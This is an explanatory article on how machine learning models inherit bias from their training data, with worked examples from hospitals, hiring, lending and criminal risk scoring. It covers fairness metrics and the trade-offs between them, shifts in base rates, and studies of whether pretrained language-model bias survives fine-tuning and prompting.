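# Bias that machine learning models inherit from their training data, in healthcare and business

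## How a model takes on the assumptions of its training data

A machine learning model is a computer program that derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. It inherits bias from its training data when those rules reflect something peculiar to the examples, such as who was in them or how people kept the records, and an organisation then relies on the model where that peculiarity does not hold. *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship* (Rozenblit, Labkoff and Safran, 2026) describes a model trained at an academic medical centre where doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, very aggressively. The model would have learned different signals at a community hospital, so using it there can harm patients even though neither hospital's records are wrong. In business, the American company HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants.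 Nearly 80 per cent of its applicant data comes from North America and 6 per cent from Australia and New Zealand, according to Information Age's *AI in hiring risks harm at unprecedented speed and scale*. The legal scholar Natalie Sheard, whose study *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* examines employers' use of such systems, considers the risk of discrimination high wherever employers use the tool on populations that its data barely cover.

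A model's training-data context is the population, place, period, recording habits and purposes behind the data it learned from. Its deployment context is the population, place, period and purpose for which people use it.

### What training changes

Most current models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, its weight. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the process, the model produces an output for a training example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights wherever the output was wrong. After enough rounds the weights hold patterns that nobody wrote down. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, express the goal as a search for the function *f* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

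E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P̂ [ J(f(x), y) ]

Here *x* is the description of a case, *y* is the recorded answer, *J* is the penalty for a wrong output, and P̂ is the mix of cases in the training data. The penalty is averaged over P̂, even if the model is later used on a different mix of people. The target is the recorded answer *y*, which may be wrong.

A hospital risk score or a credit model is often trained once, on a table of past cases. Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text, are trained in stages. Pretraining exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and produces a "base model" with broad, general patterns. Fine-tuning changes the weights again by training the model on a smaller set of data, such as radiological images, for a particular task. Post-training covers everything after pretraining that shapes behaviour.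 It includes fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the others.

Prompting does not change a model's weights. A doctor who types "most of our patients are over eighty" gives the model information for that one answer, but the weights are the same for the next user.

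### Four routes from context to bias

Some people are missing from the training data. If a clinic builds a fall-risk model from smartphone step counts and few of its oldest patients own the phone, the model will have the least data on the patients who fall most often. An average error rate can hide this kind of problem. If a group supplies 5 per cent of the examples and the model is wrong on 40 per cent of them, but on only 10 per cent of everyone else, the overall error is just 11.5 per cent. Suresh and Guttag point out that a model can do worse on a small minority even when the sample matches the population exactly, because the group still supplies few examples. HireVue's speech transcription, which comes from an outside supplier, has an error rate below 10 per cent for speakers of US English and a higher one for non-native speakers with accents from other countries.

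The patients missing from hospital data are often the sickest. *Moving beyond the empty cell* (El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026), a review in PLOS Digital Health, cites Australian research in which Indigenous patients were almost four times as likely as others to discharge themselves from intensive care. Patients who left against medical advice had a 46 per cent higher risk of death over the following eight years. The hospital cannot record what happens to patients after they leave, so a mortality model trained on its records will underestimate how ill such patients are.

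Bias can also enter through measurement. A call centre might train a model to identify good workers by using calls closed per hour. Staff who take the difficult calls close fewer, so the model rates them lower. Calls per hour is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing that matters, as health spending stood in for health need in one well-known American algorithm. Instruments can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. El Mir and colleagues describe how pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, give falsely high readings on heavily pigmented skin, so a patient who needs oxygen can have a healthy reading on record.

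Some training data records people's decisions as though they were facts. A law firm might train a screening model on twenty years of its partners' hiring decisions, labelling everyone they hired "suitable". If the partners passed over applicants who had taken parental leave, the model will treat parental leave as a sign of unsuitability. It will also score well in testing, because the test cases are labelled using the same partners' decisions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the same problem in rankings built from human comparisons, where standard methods count the evaluators' prejudice as merit.

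Suresh and Guttag use two hypothetical cases to show why it matters how bias enters a model. In the first, an engineer finds that her smile detector misses more women than men, and collecting more pictures of women narrows the gap. In the second, her colleague tries the same remedy on a model that rates few women as suitable for a job, but it doesn't help. His labels are human ratings, so adding more of them only teaches the model the raters' habits more thoroughly.

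The last route is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but cannot be relied on to predict it elsewhere. Suppose that for one year a broker of risky loans uploaded all its applications to a bank overnight. A model trained on that year's data learns that applications made after midnight end in default, and later turns down nurses who apply when their shift ends. El Mir and colleagues found a real pattern that could mislead a model in this way. In their study of almost 25,000 intensive-care patients, staff measured blood sugar 6 per cent more often in Black patients and 11 per cent more often in Hispanic patients than in White patients, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. A model will treat frequent testing as a sign of severe illness if that improves its predictions, but the frequency of testing partly reflects the staff's expectations.

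Real systems mix these routes. The blood-sugar example is a shortcut, but it exists because of human decisions about whom to test.

### What "bias" can mean

Birhane (2026), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry *Algorithmic Bias*, defines the term to cover prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate and otherwise disparate outcomes connected with attributes such as race or gender. People do use the word this broadly, but one of these problems can occur without the others. Statistical error is the rate at which a model gets things wrong. Unequal error is a difference between groups in that rate or in the kind of mistake. Calling treatment unjust is a moral judgment that someone received worse than they were owed.

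A blood-test model that misses one in five cases among both men and women makes many errors, but at the same rate for both groups. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) illustrates the difference between error and inequality with a hiring model and two groups of applicants, drawn as circles and triangles. Two different dividing lines between "accept" and "reject" give the same overall accuracy, but one makes the model more accurate for triangles, while the other makes it equally accurate for both groups. A developer therefore cannot tell from the overall accuracy which line the model is using.

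A model can be unjust even when its training data is accurate, which Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. An accurate record of crime would still reflect the circumstances that led to more crime in poor neighbourhoods, and a model that reproduced it could still do harm there. Ferrara adds that a model's results can look equal when it favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, because the two effects cancel in the totals even though individuals still face different rules.

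A gap between groups may have an acceptable explanation. Ferrara gives the example of a model whose output correlates with gender only because gender correlates with education, which is relevant to the task. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* treats whether a difference is objectionable as a separate moral question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also distinguishes being treated worse than others from not being treated as one should be. A man rejected by a careless model can object on the second ground even if the model is equally careless with everyone.

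Researchers have still found ways to measure parts of the idea. Suppose a bank's model approves or rejects loans for 100 applicants from each of two groups, and the bank somehow finds out who would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 40 | 16 |
| Would not repay, and the model approves | 10 | 16 |
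| All approvals | 50 | 32 |

Demographic parity requires the model to approve equal shares of each group. The model doesn't meet this requirement, since it approves 50 per cent of group A and 32 per cent of group B. It does meet equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. In both groups, it approves 80 per cent of those who would repay (40 of 50 in A, 16 of 20 in B) and 20 per cent of those who would not (10 of 50 in A, 16 of 80 in B). Calibration requires predicted risks to match the rates at which outcomes occur. If the bank reads an approval as an 80 per cent chance of repayment, its estimate is correct for group A but far too high for group B, where only half of the approved applicants repay.

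The conflict arises because the groups have different base rates: 50 per cent of group A would repay, but only 20 per cent of group B. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, and would therefore fail demographic parity. Researchers have also proved that, except in special cases, no model can satisfy both equalized odds and calibration when base rates differ. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher objects to the common practice of treating such measures as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness, and proposes treating them as evidence instead. On that view, the gap in approvals is a reason to investigate why so few people in group B would repay. The bank may be offering them worse terms, for example.

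### Errors of context, and data without it

In *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*, Li and colleagues use "contextual error" for an output that looks reasonable but misses something critical about the patient or the situation. For example, a patient arrives at an emergency department with severe symptoms and has never followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. A reminder to book the appointment seems sensible, but it doesn't help if the patient lives hours from the clinic or cannot take time off work. When patients receive different scores because of demographic attributes, without clinical justification, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to biased training data and to modelling choices. They propose a model that adjusts its reasoning to the setting at the moment of use, without retraining.

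El Mir and colleagues start earlier, with how the data are recorded. Statisticians classify missing data by whether the gaps occur purely by chance, depend on other recorded values, or depend on the missing value itself. They claim that health data are "essentially never" missing at random, because gaps follow social conditions. A night nurse, for example, may let a patient who speaks no English sleep through a blood-sugar check because waking them would mean finding an interpreter. In the intensive-care data, English speakers were 8 per cent more likely to have the measurement. Analysts commonly fill such gaps with estimates, which makes the table look complete and removes the evidence that a check was missed.

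"Essentially never" is stronger than the review's evidence supports. The review reports no experiment of its own, and the differences in testing are modest, with confidence intervals that begin at 1 per cent. Statistics also has a category for data that are not missing at random, so the criticism applies more to common practice than to the theory. The argument is strongest where patients are missing from the data entirely. In the United States, Black people whose hearts stop outside hospital are less likely to be resuscitated and taken to one, and methods for filling in missing values cannot add patients who were never recorded. An adjustment at the moment of use, of the kind Li and colleagues want, would have the same problem unless someone supplied the missing facts.

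Even better records would still reflect the institution that produced them. Rozenblit and colleagues distinguish poor data quality, which hospitals can improve, from the "institutional fingerprint" that local workflows, billing incentives and shortages leave on every dataset, however good it is. Pooling data from several hospitals may not remove this fingerprint. In *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, Maris and colleagues (2026) warn that federated learning, which trains one model across institutions without sharing their raw records, can separate the data even further from the setting that produced them.

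### Why inheritance needs testing in each system

Developers also create bias through their own choices, so none of this shows that a given model's bias came from its data. That has to be tested for each system.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) examines the gap in average score between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group when an algorithm screens job applicants. It divides the gap into four parts, only some of which are properties of the data. Three come from the outcome the designers chose to predict, the inputs they supplied, and the training procedure. The fourth is the gap in the groups' actual average productivity, which the paper attributes to structural disadvantage.

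The training procedure can introduce bias on its own. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports tests on data designed to have groups of equal size and no relation between group and label. Models still widened the differences in performance between groups, by amounts that varied from model to model. Using real medical images, Forde (2021) found in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* that the metric developers use to choose among finished models can bias the choice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists other sources of bias, including the use of a single model for subgroups in which the same features predict different outcomes.

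Findings conflict on how much post-training adds to or removes from the bias a language model learns in pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that models kept the cognitive biases of their pretraining even when researchers swapped the instruction data used to fine-tune them. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found a larger role for post-training in a different kind of bias, the tendency to follow a misleading cue in the question. Base models almost never followed such cues. Their internal activity contained a faint trace of the bias, which post-training amplified three- to fivefold.

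In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared the hiring decisions of ten models before and after post-training. They found the post-trained versions 3.6 per cent less likely to call back older applicants. The shift appeared in eight of the ten models. In the one model family whose intermediate versions they could examine, the age bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, the same stage that most improved the model's ability to match applicants' skills to the job.

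A bias that appears during fine-tuning could be inherited from the fine-tuning data. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) could check this in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* because the developer of the OLMo 3 models publishes both the training data and the version of the model after each stage. They asked each version for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating a gender. The odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, and 3.14 times after the last stage. Yet the fine-tuning text had only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones and associated most of the 15 occupations mainly with men, so simply copying it would not produce such a shift. They did not audit the preference data used in the next stage, which may explain some of the later increase but cannot explain the first.

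Comparisons of this kind also assume that post-training has not influenced the base model, which is not always true. Earlier post-trained models filtered the pretraining data for Qwen2.5, a Chinese model family, and generated some of it.

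## What theory predicts when training and use differ

Users have to test whether a particular model inherited a bias, but they can calculate the size of some errors. Suppose patients with a certain symptom have a 20 per cent risk of a disease in group A and a 40 per cent risk in group B, perhaps because of an exposure that nobody records. Group A supplies 90 per cent of the training data, the symptom is equally common in both groups, and the model has no information about which group a patient belongs to. It predicts a 22 per cent risk for every patient with the symptom.

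### Why a model fits the average

The 22 per cent comes from the penalty that training minimises. A common choice is the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a patient who has the disease and 0 for one who doesn't. If a fraction *r* of the patients with the symptom have the disease, and the model gives all of them the same prediction *q*, the average penalty is

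r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = (q − r)² + r(1 − r)

Only the first term on the right depends on the prediction, and it is smallest when *q* equals *r*. In a mixed population, *r* is the average of the groups' risks, weighted by each group's share of the patients with the symptom:

r = 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.22

The prediction is 2 points too high for group A and 18 points too low for group B. If the symptom were twice as common in group B, that group would carry more weight and the prediction would rise to about 24 per cent.

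Adding a million patients in the same mix would only make the estimate of 22 per cent more precise. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, compare a model's penalty with that of the best possible score that also uses the group. They split the excess into three parts, which come from limited data, too simple a model, and differences in risk between groups whose members have the same inputs. In this example the third part is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.0036, and neither more data nor a larger model reduces it. Balancing the sample doesn't solve the problem either, because with equal numbers from each group the prediction becomes 30 per cent, which is 10 points wrong for everybody.

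In practice, other features often supply the information the model lacks about the group or the exposure. Liu and colleagues trained a simple model on American census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Leaving out the group variable made the scores only slightly less calibrated for each group. They expect calibration by group wherever the data are plentiful, the model is flexible enough, and the remaining features roughly reveal the group. Their guarantee is weaker for small groups, because its upper limit on calibration error is three times as high for a group that makes up 10 per cent of the data as for one that makes up 90 per cent.

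A model that is given group membership as an input can still make more mistakes about one group than the other. If it must predict yes or no in the example, its best prediction is "no" for everyone, which is wrong for 20 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) calls this error noise, the error that remains even for the best possible predictor using the available variables. The paper separates noise from variance, which is error due to the particular training sample drawn, and from bias in the narrow statistical sense, which is a model's inability to fit the pattern. More examples reduce variance. A developer can reduce a gap in noise by adding new variables, such as a blood test that separates the 40 per cent from the rest. Without new variables, Chen and colleagues prove, a developer can close that gap only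 by departing from the best available predictions.

### A perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

These results take the recorded outcome as correct. Suppose instead that an insurer offers extra care to patients whose predicted cost exceeds a cutoff *c*, and that a patient in group B generates 70 per cent of the cost of a patient in group A with the same need. If need is *n*, measured so that it equals cost in group A, the rule works as follows:

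Group A qualifies when n > c.
Group B qualifies when 0.7n > c, which means n > 1.43c.

Patients in group B must therefore need about 43 per cent more care to get the same help, even if the model predicts every cost exactly. The number of people this excludes depends on how need is distributed. If need follows the same exponential curve in both groups, with many people needing little care and a few needing a lot, a cutoff that admits 10 per cent of group A admits less than 4 per cent of group B.

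Comparing predictions with recorded costs would not reveal the bias, because the model is calibrated for both groups. Including the group as an input solved the problem with the symptom, but here it would only help the model reproduce group B's lower spending. The insurer could divide group B's predicted costs by 0.7, but it would have to get that number from a separate measure of need, because cost records can't provide it.

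### Why the fairness measures conflict

Correct labels would not remove the conflict between fairness measures. The model in the earlier loan example met equalized odds, but its positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive prediction who turn out to have the outcome, was 80 per cent in group A and 50 per cent in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the identity that ties the quantities together. With *p* for the base rate, PPV for positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, it is

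FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

True positives make up *p* × TPR of the group, and for each one there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives on average. Dividing the false positives by 1 − *p*, the share of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate. For the loans, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in group A and 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2 in group B.

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives. Chouldechova applied this result to COMPAS, American software that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally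 predictive for both groups. Both statements can be true because the groups' reoffending rates differed. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended. At those rates, if predictive values and true positive rates were equal, the false positive rate would have to be 63 per cent higher for Black defendants.

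Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They require calibration within each group. They also require that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who don't. Call these averages *y* and *x*. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to the number of its members who have the outcome, so

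(1 − p)x + py = p, or x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, but the right side differs if their base rates differ. Both groups can then satisfy the equation only if prediction is perfect, where *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. If the base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but the easiest way is to give everyone the base rate, which doesn't tell people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge's estimates.

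Ordinary training tends to favour calibration. Liu and colleagues prove that as a model approaches the best achievable predictions, its scores become calibrated by group, while its departure from equalized odds stays above a minimum. That minimum grows as the difference in base rates between groups increases and as the outcome becomes harder to predict. Unequal false positive rates therefore do not by themselves show that the training data were faulty. The recorded base rates may still be biased. Tools that predict reoffending usually measure it by new arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

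### When only the base rates change

The impossibility results hold within a single population. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider a model trained on one population and used on another. They let each group's base rate change, but assume that people with the same outcome in the same group have the same mix of features in both populations. For example, a disease might become more common in one group while its symptoms stay the same. Within each group, the model's scores for sick people then have the same distribution as before, and so do its scores for healthy people. The true and false positive rates at any cutoff therefore stay the same, so a model that met equalized odds in training still meets it.

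The share of people flagged and the predictive value do depend on the base rate:

Share flagged = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR
PPV = (p × TPR) / share flagged

A model with an 80 per cent true positive rate and a 10 per cent false positive rate would divide 1,000 people as follows.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 100 | 300 |
| Have it, and the model flags them | 80 | 240 |
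| Do not have it, and the model flags them | 90 | 70 |
| All flagged | 170 (17%) | 310 (31%) |
| Predictive value | 47% | 77% |

If both groups start at 10 per cent and only group B rises to 30 per cent, the model still satisfies equalized odds. But it now flags 17 per cent of group A and 31 per cent of group B, so demographic parity fails. Predictive value also now differs between the groups, and staff who have learned that about half of all alerts are false will take too little notice of the alerts for group B.

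Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model cannot keep demographic parity through such changes except by coincidence. Each one-point rise in a group's base rate raises the share flagged by TPR − FPR, which is 0.7 points here. Parity holds only if the change in base rate multiplied by this difference is the same for both groups. Equal proportional changes in the base rates, which a remark in the paper loosely gives as the exception, aren't enough. If one group's rate doubled from 10 to 20 per cent and the other's from 30 to 60, the shares flagged would rise by 7 and 21 points. Predictive value stays equal across the groups if the odds of having the disease change by the same factor in both, as when one base rate goes from 10 to about 18 per cent and the other from 30 to about 46.

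On simulated data, Asiaee and Aryan found that the gap in equalized odds stayed near 0.03 however far the base rates moved, while the gap in demographic parity grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. They generated the data to satisfy their assumption, so the experiment confirms the formulas but cannot show that real populations change this way.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) argues that whether a model's true and false positive rates stay the same in a new setting depends on whether it predicts a cause from its effects or an effect from its causes. In diagnosis, the model predicts a disease from symptoms that the disease causes. A specialist hospital may see more of the disease than a family doctor does, but the symptoms of a given disease can be the same in both places, as Asiaee and Aryan assume. If they are, the true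 and false positive rates stay the same. In prognosis, the model predicts a future event, such as a heart attack, from its causes, such as age and cholesterol. The specialist hospital has a different mix of ages, but two people with the same risk factors may have the same risk wherever they are treated. If so, the model stays calibrated, but its true and false positive rates change.

Asiaee and Aryan give credit risk and reoffending as examples of the kind of change they study. By van Amsterdam's reasoning, both look more like prognosis. For example, the low income on a loan application can lead to a later missed payment, but not the reverse. A lending model that satisfies equalized odds may therefore stop doing so when the lender's customers change.

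Van Amsterdam tested the theory on 1,170 validation studies of 342 models for heart and blood-vessel disease. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The change in AUC between the original study and the later one varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. However, only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models. The data also contained no figures on calibration, so half of the theory remained untested.

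The assumption can also fail in diagnosis. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, report that a test developed where a disease is common typically has a lower true positive rate and a lower false positive rate when used where the disease is rare. For instance, patients at a local clinic may have milder disease that is harder to detect. Equalized odds would then still hold only if each rate changed by the same amount in both groups.

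### Predictions built on clinicians' decisions

Some inputs record what staff already think. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood test for lactate, the order goes into the patient's record, and a model that uses the record raises its estimate of the risk. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this from data leakage, in which a model uses information that did not yet exist at the time of the prediction. The lactate order does exist by then, but it was placed because somebody suspected sepsis, so a model that relies on it may be of little use before anybody suspects sepsis.

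Such signals can be very informative. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospital stays. Its models used only administrative data and records of staff activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, yet they came close to the published performance of models that used the full record. Yang and colleagues also cite an evaluation of an early sepsis model from Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems. The model's AUC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

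An updated version of the model did much better. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only to 0.80 to 0.90 when evaluators excluded predictions made after the first relevant order. Evaluators therefore have to measure dependence on clinicians' decisions separately for each model. Yang and colleagues add that these drops don't measure the contribution of clinical judgment exactly, because excluding later predictions also changes the mix of patients and the time left before the outcome.

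The paper's appendix contains an example like the one about the symptom, except that the model averages over clinicians. Two groups of clinicians each treat the same number of patients, half of whom are deteriorating. They place an order whenever they suspect deterioration. One group's judgment is right 90 per cent of the time and the other's 60 per cent, but the model's data show only whether they placed an order.

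| | More reliable clinicians | Less reliable clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk after an order | 75% | 75% |
| True risk after an order | 90% | 60% |
| Average squared error | 0.1125 | 0.2625 |

For the less reliable group, the model does worse than predicting 50 per cent for everyone, which would give an average squared error of 0.25. Both groups place orders for half of their patients, so a hospital that monitored only the number of orders would find no difference. Yang and colleagues suggest this as a possible mechanism but do not measure how often it occurs. By the same arithmetic, errors would differ between patient groups if staff recognised deterioration less reliably in one group than in another.

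A model can also seem to give earlier warning than it does. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at nine o'clock and orders a test, the model issues an alert at ten because of the order, and the diagnosis enters the record at two in the afternoon. The alert came four hours before the recorded diagnosis but an hour after the doctor suspected sepsis. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can predict an event perfectly and still issue every alert after the clinician has recognised the problem. Removing orders from the inputs may not solve this, because suspicion also prompts staff to take more measurements. Suspicion can also affect the label, for example if a hospital dates sepsis from the first antibiotic.

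### How a deployer could check the assumptions

A hospital can check for the averaging problem by comparing predictions with local outcomes in each group. Among 100 patients in group B with the symptom, a model that gives each a 22 per cent risk would predict 22 cases, but about 40 would occur. Among only 20 patients, it would predict 4 or 5 cases and about 8 would occur, but chance would produce at least 8 about one time in twenty even if the prediction were right. The hospital may therefore need months of data for small groups. Chen and colleagues plot each group's error against the number of training examples to find out whether more would help. If the curve has levelled off, the developer needs new variables or a different kind of model.

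When the label is a proxy, the hospital has to compare the groups on something else. It could take patients with the same predicted cost and have clinicians assess their need without seeing the prediction. In the insurance example, the patients from group B would have 43 per cent more need.

Changes in base rates are easier to estimate, because the hospital can do it before it knows any outcomes. One of the methods that Asiaee and Aryan use amounts to solving the formula for the share flagged:

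p = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the model in the table flags 31 per cent of a group, the estimated base rate is 0.21 / 0.7, or 30 per cent. A hospital could use this estimate to adjust the model's predictions or cutoffs, but it can be badly wrong if the model's error rates have changed too. Suppose the model moves to a clinic where 10 per cent of patients have the disease, and milder cases lower the true positive rate to 60 per cent and the false positive rate to 5 per cent. It would flag 10.5 per cent of patients, and the formula would give a base rate below 1 per cent. To detect this error, the clinic has to establish the true outcome for a sample of patients in each group, including some the model did not flag.

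Van Amsterdam argues that when a model's calibration and AUC both stay the same across several sites, this shows only that the sites were too similar to test the model. Better evidence would be a stable AUC with changing calibration for a diagnostic model, or stable calibration with a changing AUC for a prognostic one.

For models that may depend on clinicians' decisions, Yang and colleagues recommend finding out when and why each important input enters the record. The hospital can then run the model on live data without showing staff its output, and evaluate only the predictions made before the first sign of suspicion, such as an order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a blood culture. It should repeat the analysis with other signs, because none of them marks exactly when staff became concerned. If the model performs well only after that point, Yang and colleagues advise using it only for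 patients whom staff already suspect of being ill, since it may still help rank those patients by risk.

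## Experiments on whether bias survives fine-tuning and prompting

A hospital can find out when and why an input entered its own records, but a company that builds on a general language model usually can't trace the training data this way, because a supplier pretrained the model on text the company has never seen. The company adapts the model to a task by fine-tuning it on its own examples or by writing a prompt. The company has to worry about the supplier's model if biases from pretraining survive this step; otherwise, its own data and instructions matter more.

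*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that these biases survive adaptation. To test it, researchers measure a bias before adaptation, such as how much more likely the model is to write "she" than "he" in a sentence about a nurse. After adaptation they measure a related bias, such as how much more often the finished system recognises a nurse's biography when the nurse is a woman than when the nurse is a man. They repeat both measurements for many occupations and correlate the two sets of results. A correlation of 1 means that the results, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

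The correlation between a model's biases before and after adaptation does not measure whether they shrank. Suppose a model leans towards men by 40 points for carpenters and 20 for lawyers, and towards women by 30 for nurses. If adaptation changes these figures to 20, 10 and 15, every bias has halved, but the correlation is exactly 1. It would also be 1 if every occupation moved ten points towards women. A high correlation also does not show that the earlier bias caused the later one, since the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data may reflect the same society.

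### Fine-tuned classifiers

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that fills in missing words, to predict people's occupations from their online biographies. The dataset had more than 400,000 biographies, with the pronouns removed. They separately fine-tuned the model to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Biases before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.43 across occupations in the first task, and 0.59 across terms for groups of people, such as "gay" or "Muslim", in the second.

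Steed and colleagues then altered the pretrained model, but this hardly changed the bias after fine-tuning. After an algorithm had reduced the gender bias in RoBERTa's representations of words, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon's biography if it had originally used "he" rather than "she". Even a version with random starting weights and no pretraining showed much the same pattern across occupations, so the biographies alone were enough to produce it. In a statistical analysis, a 10 per cent increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5 per cent increase in the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's. A reduction in pretrained bias as large as the algorithm had achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5 per cent in that ratio. The pretrained model mattered more in the toxicity task, but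 still less than the fine-tuning data.

Balancing the fine-tuning data, which a company can do itself, also failed to remove the bias. Equalising the pronouns within each occupation left the pattern almost unchanged. In the toxicity task, the team removed every comment that mentioned one of the group terms. This erased the original pattern of bias in the model without pretraining, but not in the pretrained model. Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had already learned from insulting uses of words like "gay" on the web.

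Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had reported more success with early corrections. They fine-tuned a model to reduce its bias, then fine-tuned it again for another task without further correction, and found that the benefit could carry over. Steed and colleagues see no contradiction with their own findings, because the earlier study's correction was itself a round of fine-tuning.

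Part of the dispute is about measurement. A model's preference for a pronoun and its success at classifying biographies are different quantities, so a low correlation between them may be weak evidence of whether bias transferred. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example from earlier work by Cao and colleagues, who compared the probabilities a model gave to stereotyped sentences with a classifier's ratings of text generated from a different dataset.

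### Prompted language models

Sivakumar and colleagues, at Apple, measured bias the same way before and after prompting. They tested Mistral 7B (7 billion weights), Falcon 40B (40 billion) and two sizes of Llama 3. The gender test, WinoBias, has 3,160 sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as a doctor asking a nurse about "her" day. The pronoun could refer to either person in half of the sentences and to only one of them in the rest.

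Before prompting, the researchers checked which occupation the model gave a higher probability as the continuation of the text. They then gave it the same choice as a multiple-choice question, either alone or after three worked examples. The bias for an occupation is the rate at which the model chooses it when the pronoun is male, minus the rate when the pronoun is female. A model that chose "doctor" in 70 per cent of the sentences with male pronouns and 40 per cent of those with female pronouns would have a bias of 30 percentage points. The table shows the average size of this bias over 40 occupations, ignoring its direction.

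| | Before prompting | Question alone | With three examples | Correlation, before and question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87 | 27.79 | 25.72 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96 | 9.88 | 11.18 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46 | 28.23 | 27.07 | 0.97 |

The paper reports correlations of at least 0.94 for all four models. The table leaves out Mistral because its published results for the question alone are identical to those for Llama 3 8B in all eight columns, probably through a copying error.

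In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell by more than half, but the correlation stayed at 0.94. The occupations the model associated most strongly with men or women were largely the same as before. A company could use the earlier test to decide which occupations to check, but the test would badly overestimate how often the prompted model makes a biased choice.

Varying the examples in the prompt didn't remove the correlation either. With 20 to 100 examples, some chosen to contradict stereotypes, it never fell below 0.90 in Llama 3 8B, although the average bias fell to 15.13 in the best case. Prompts written to reduce bias worked in some models but not in others.

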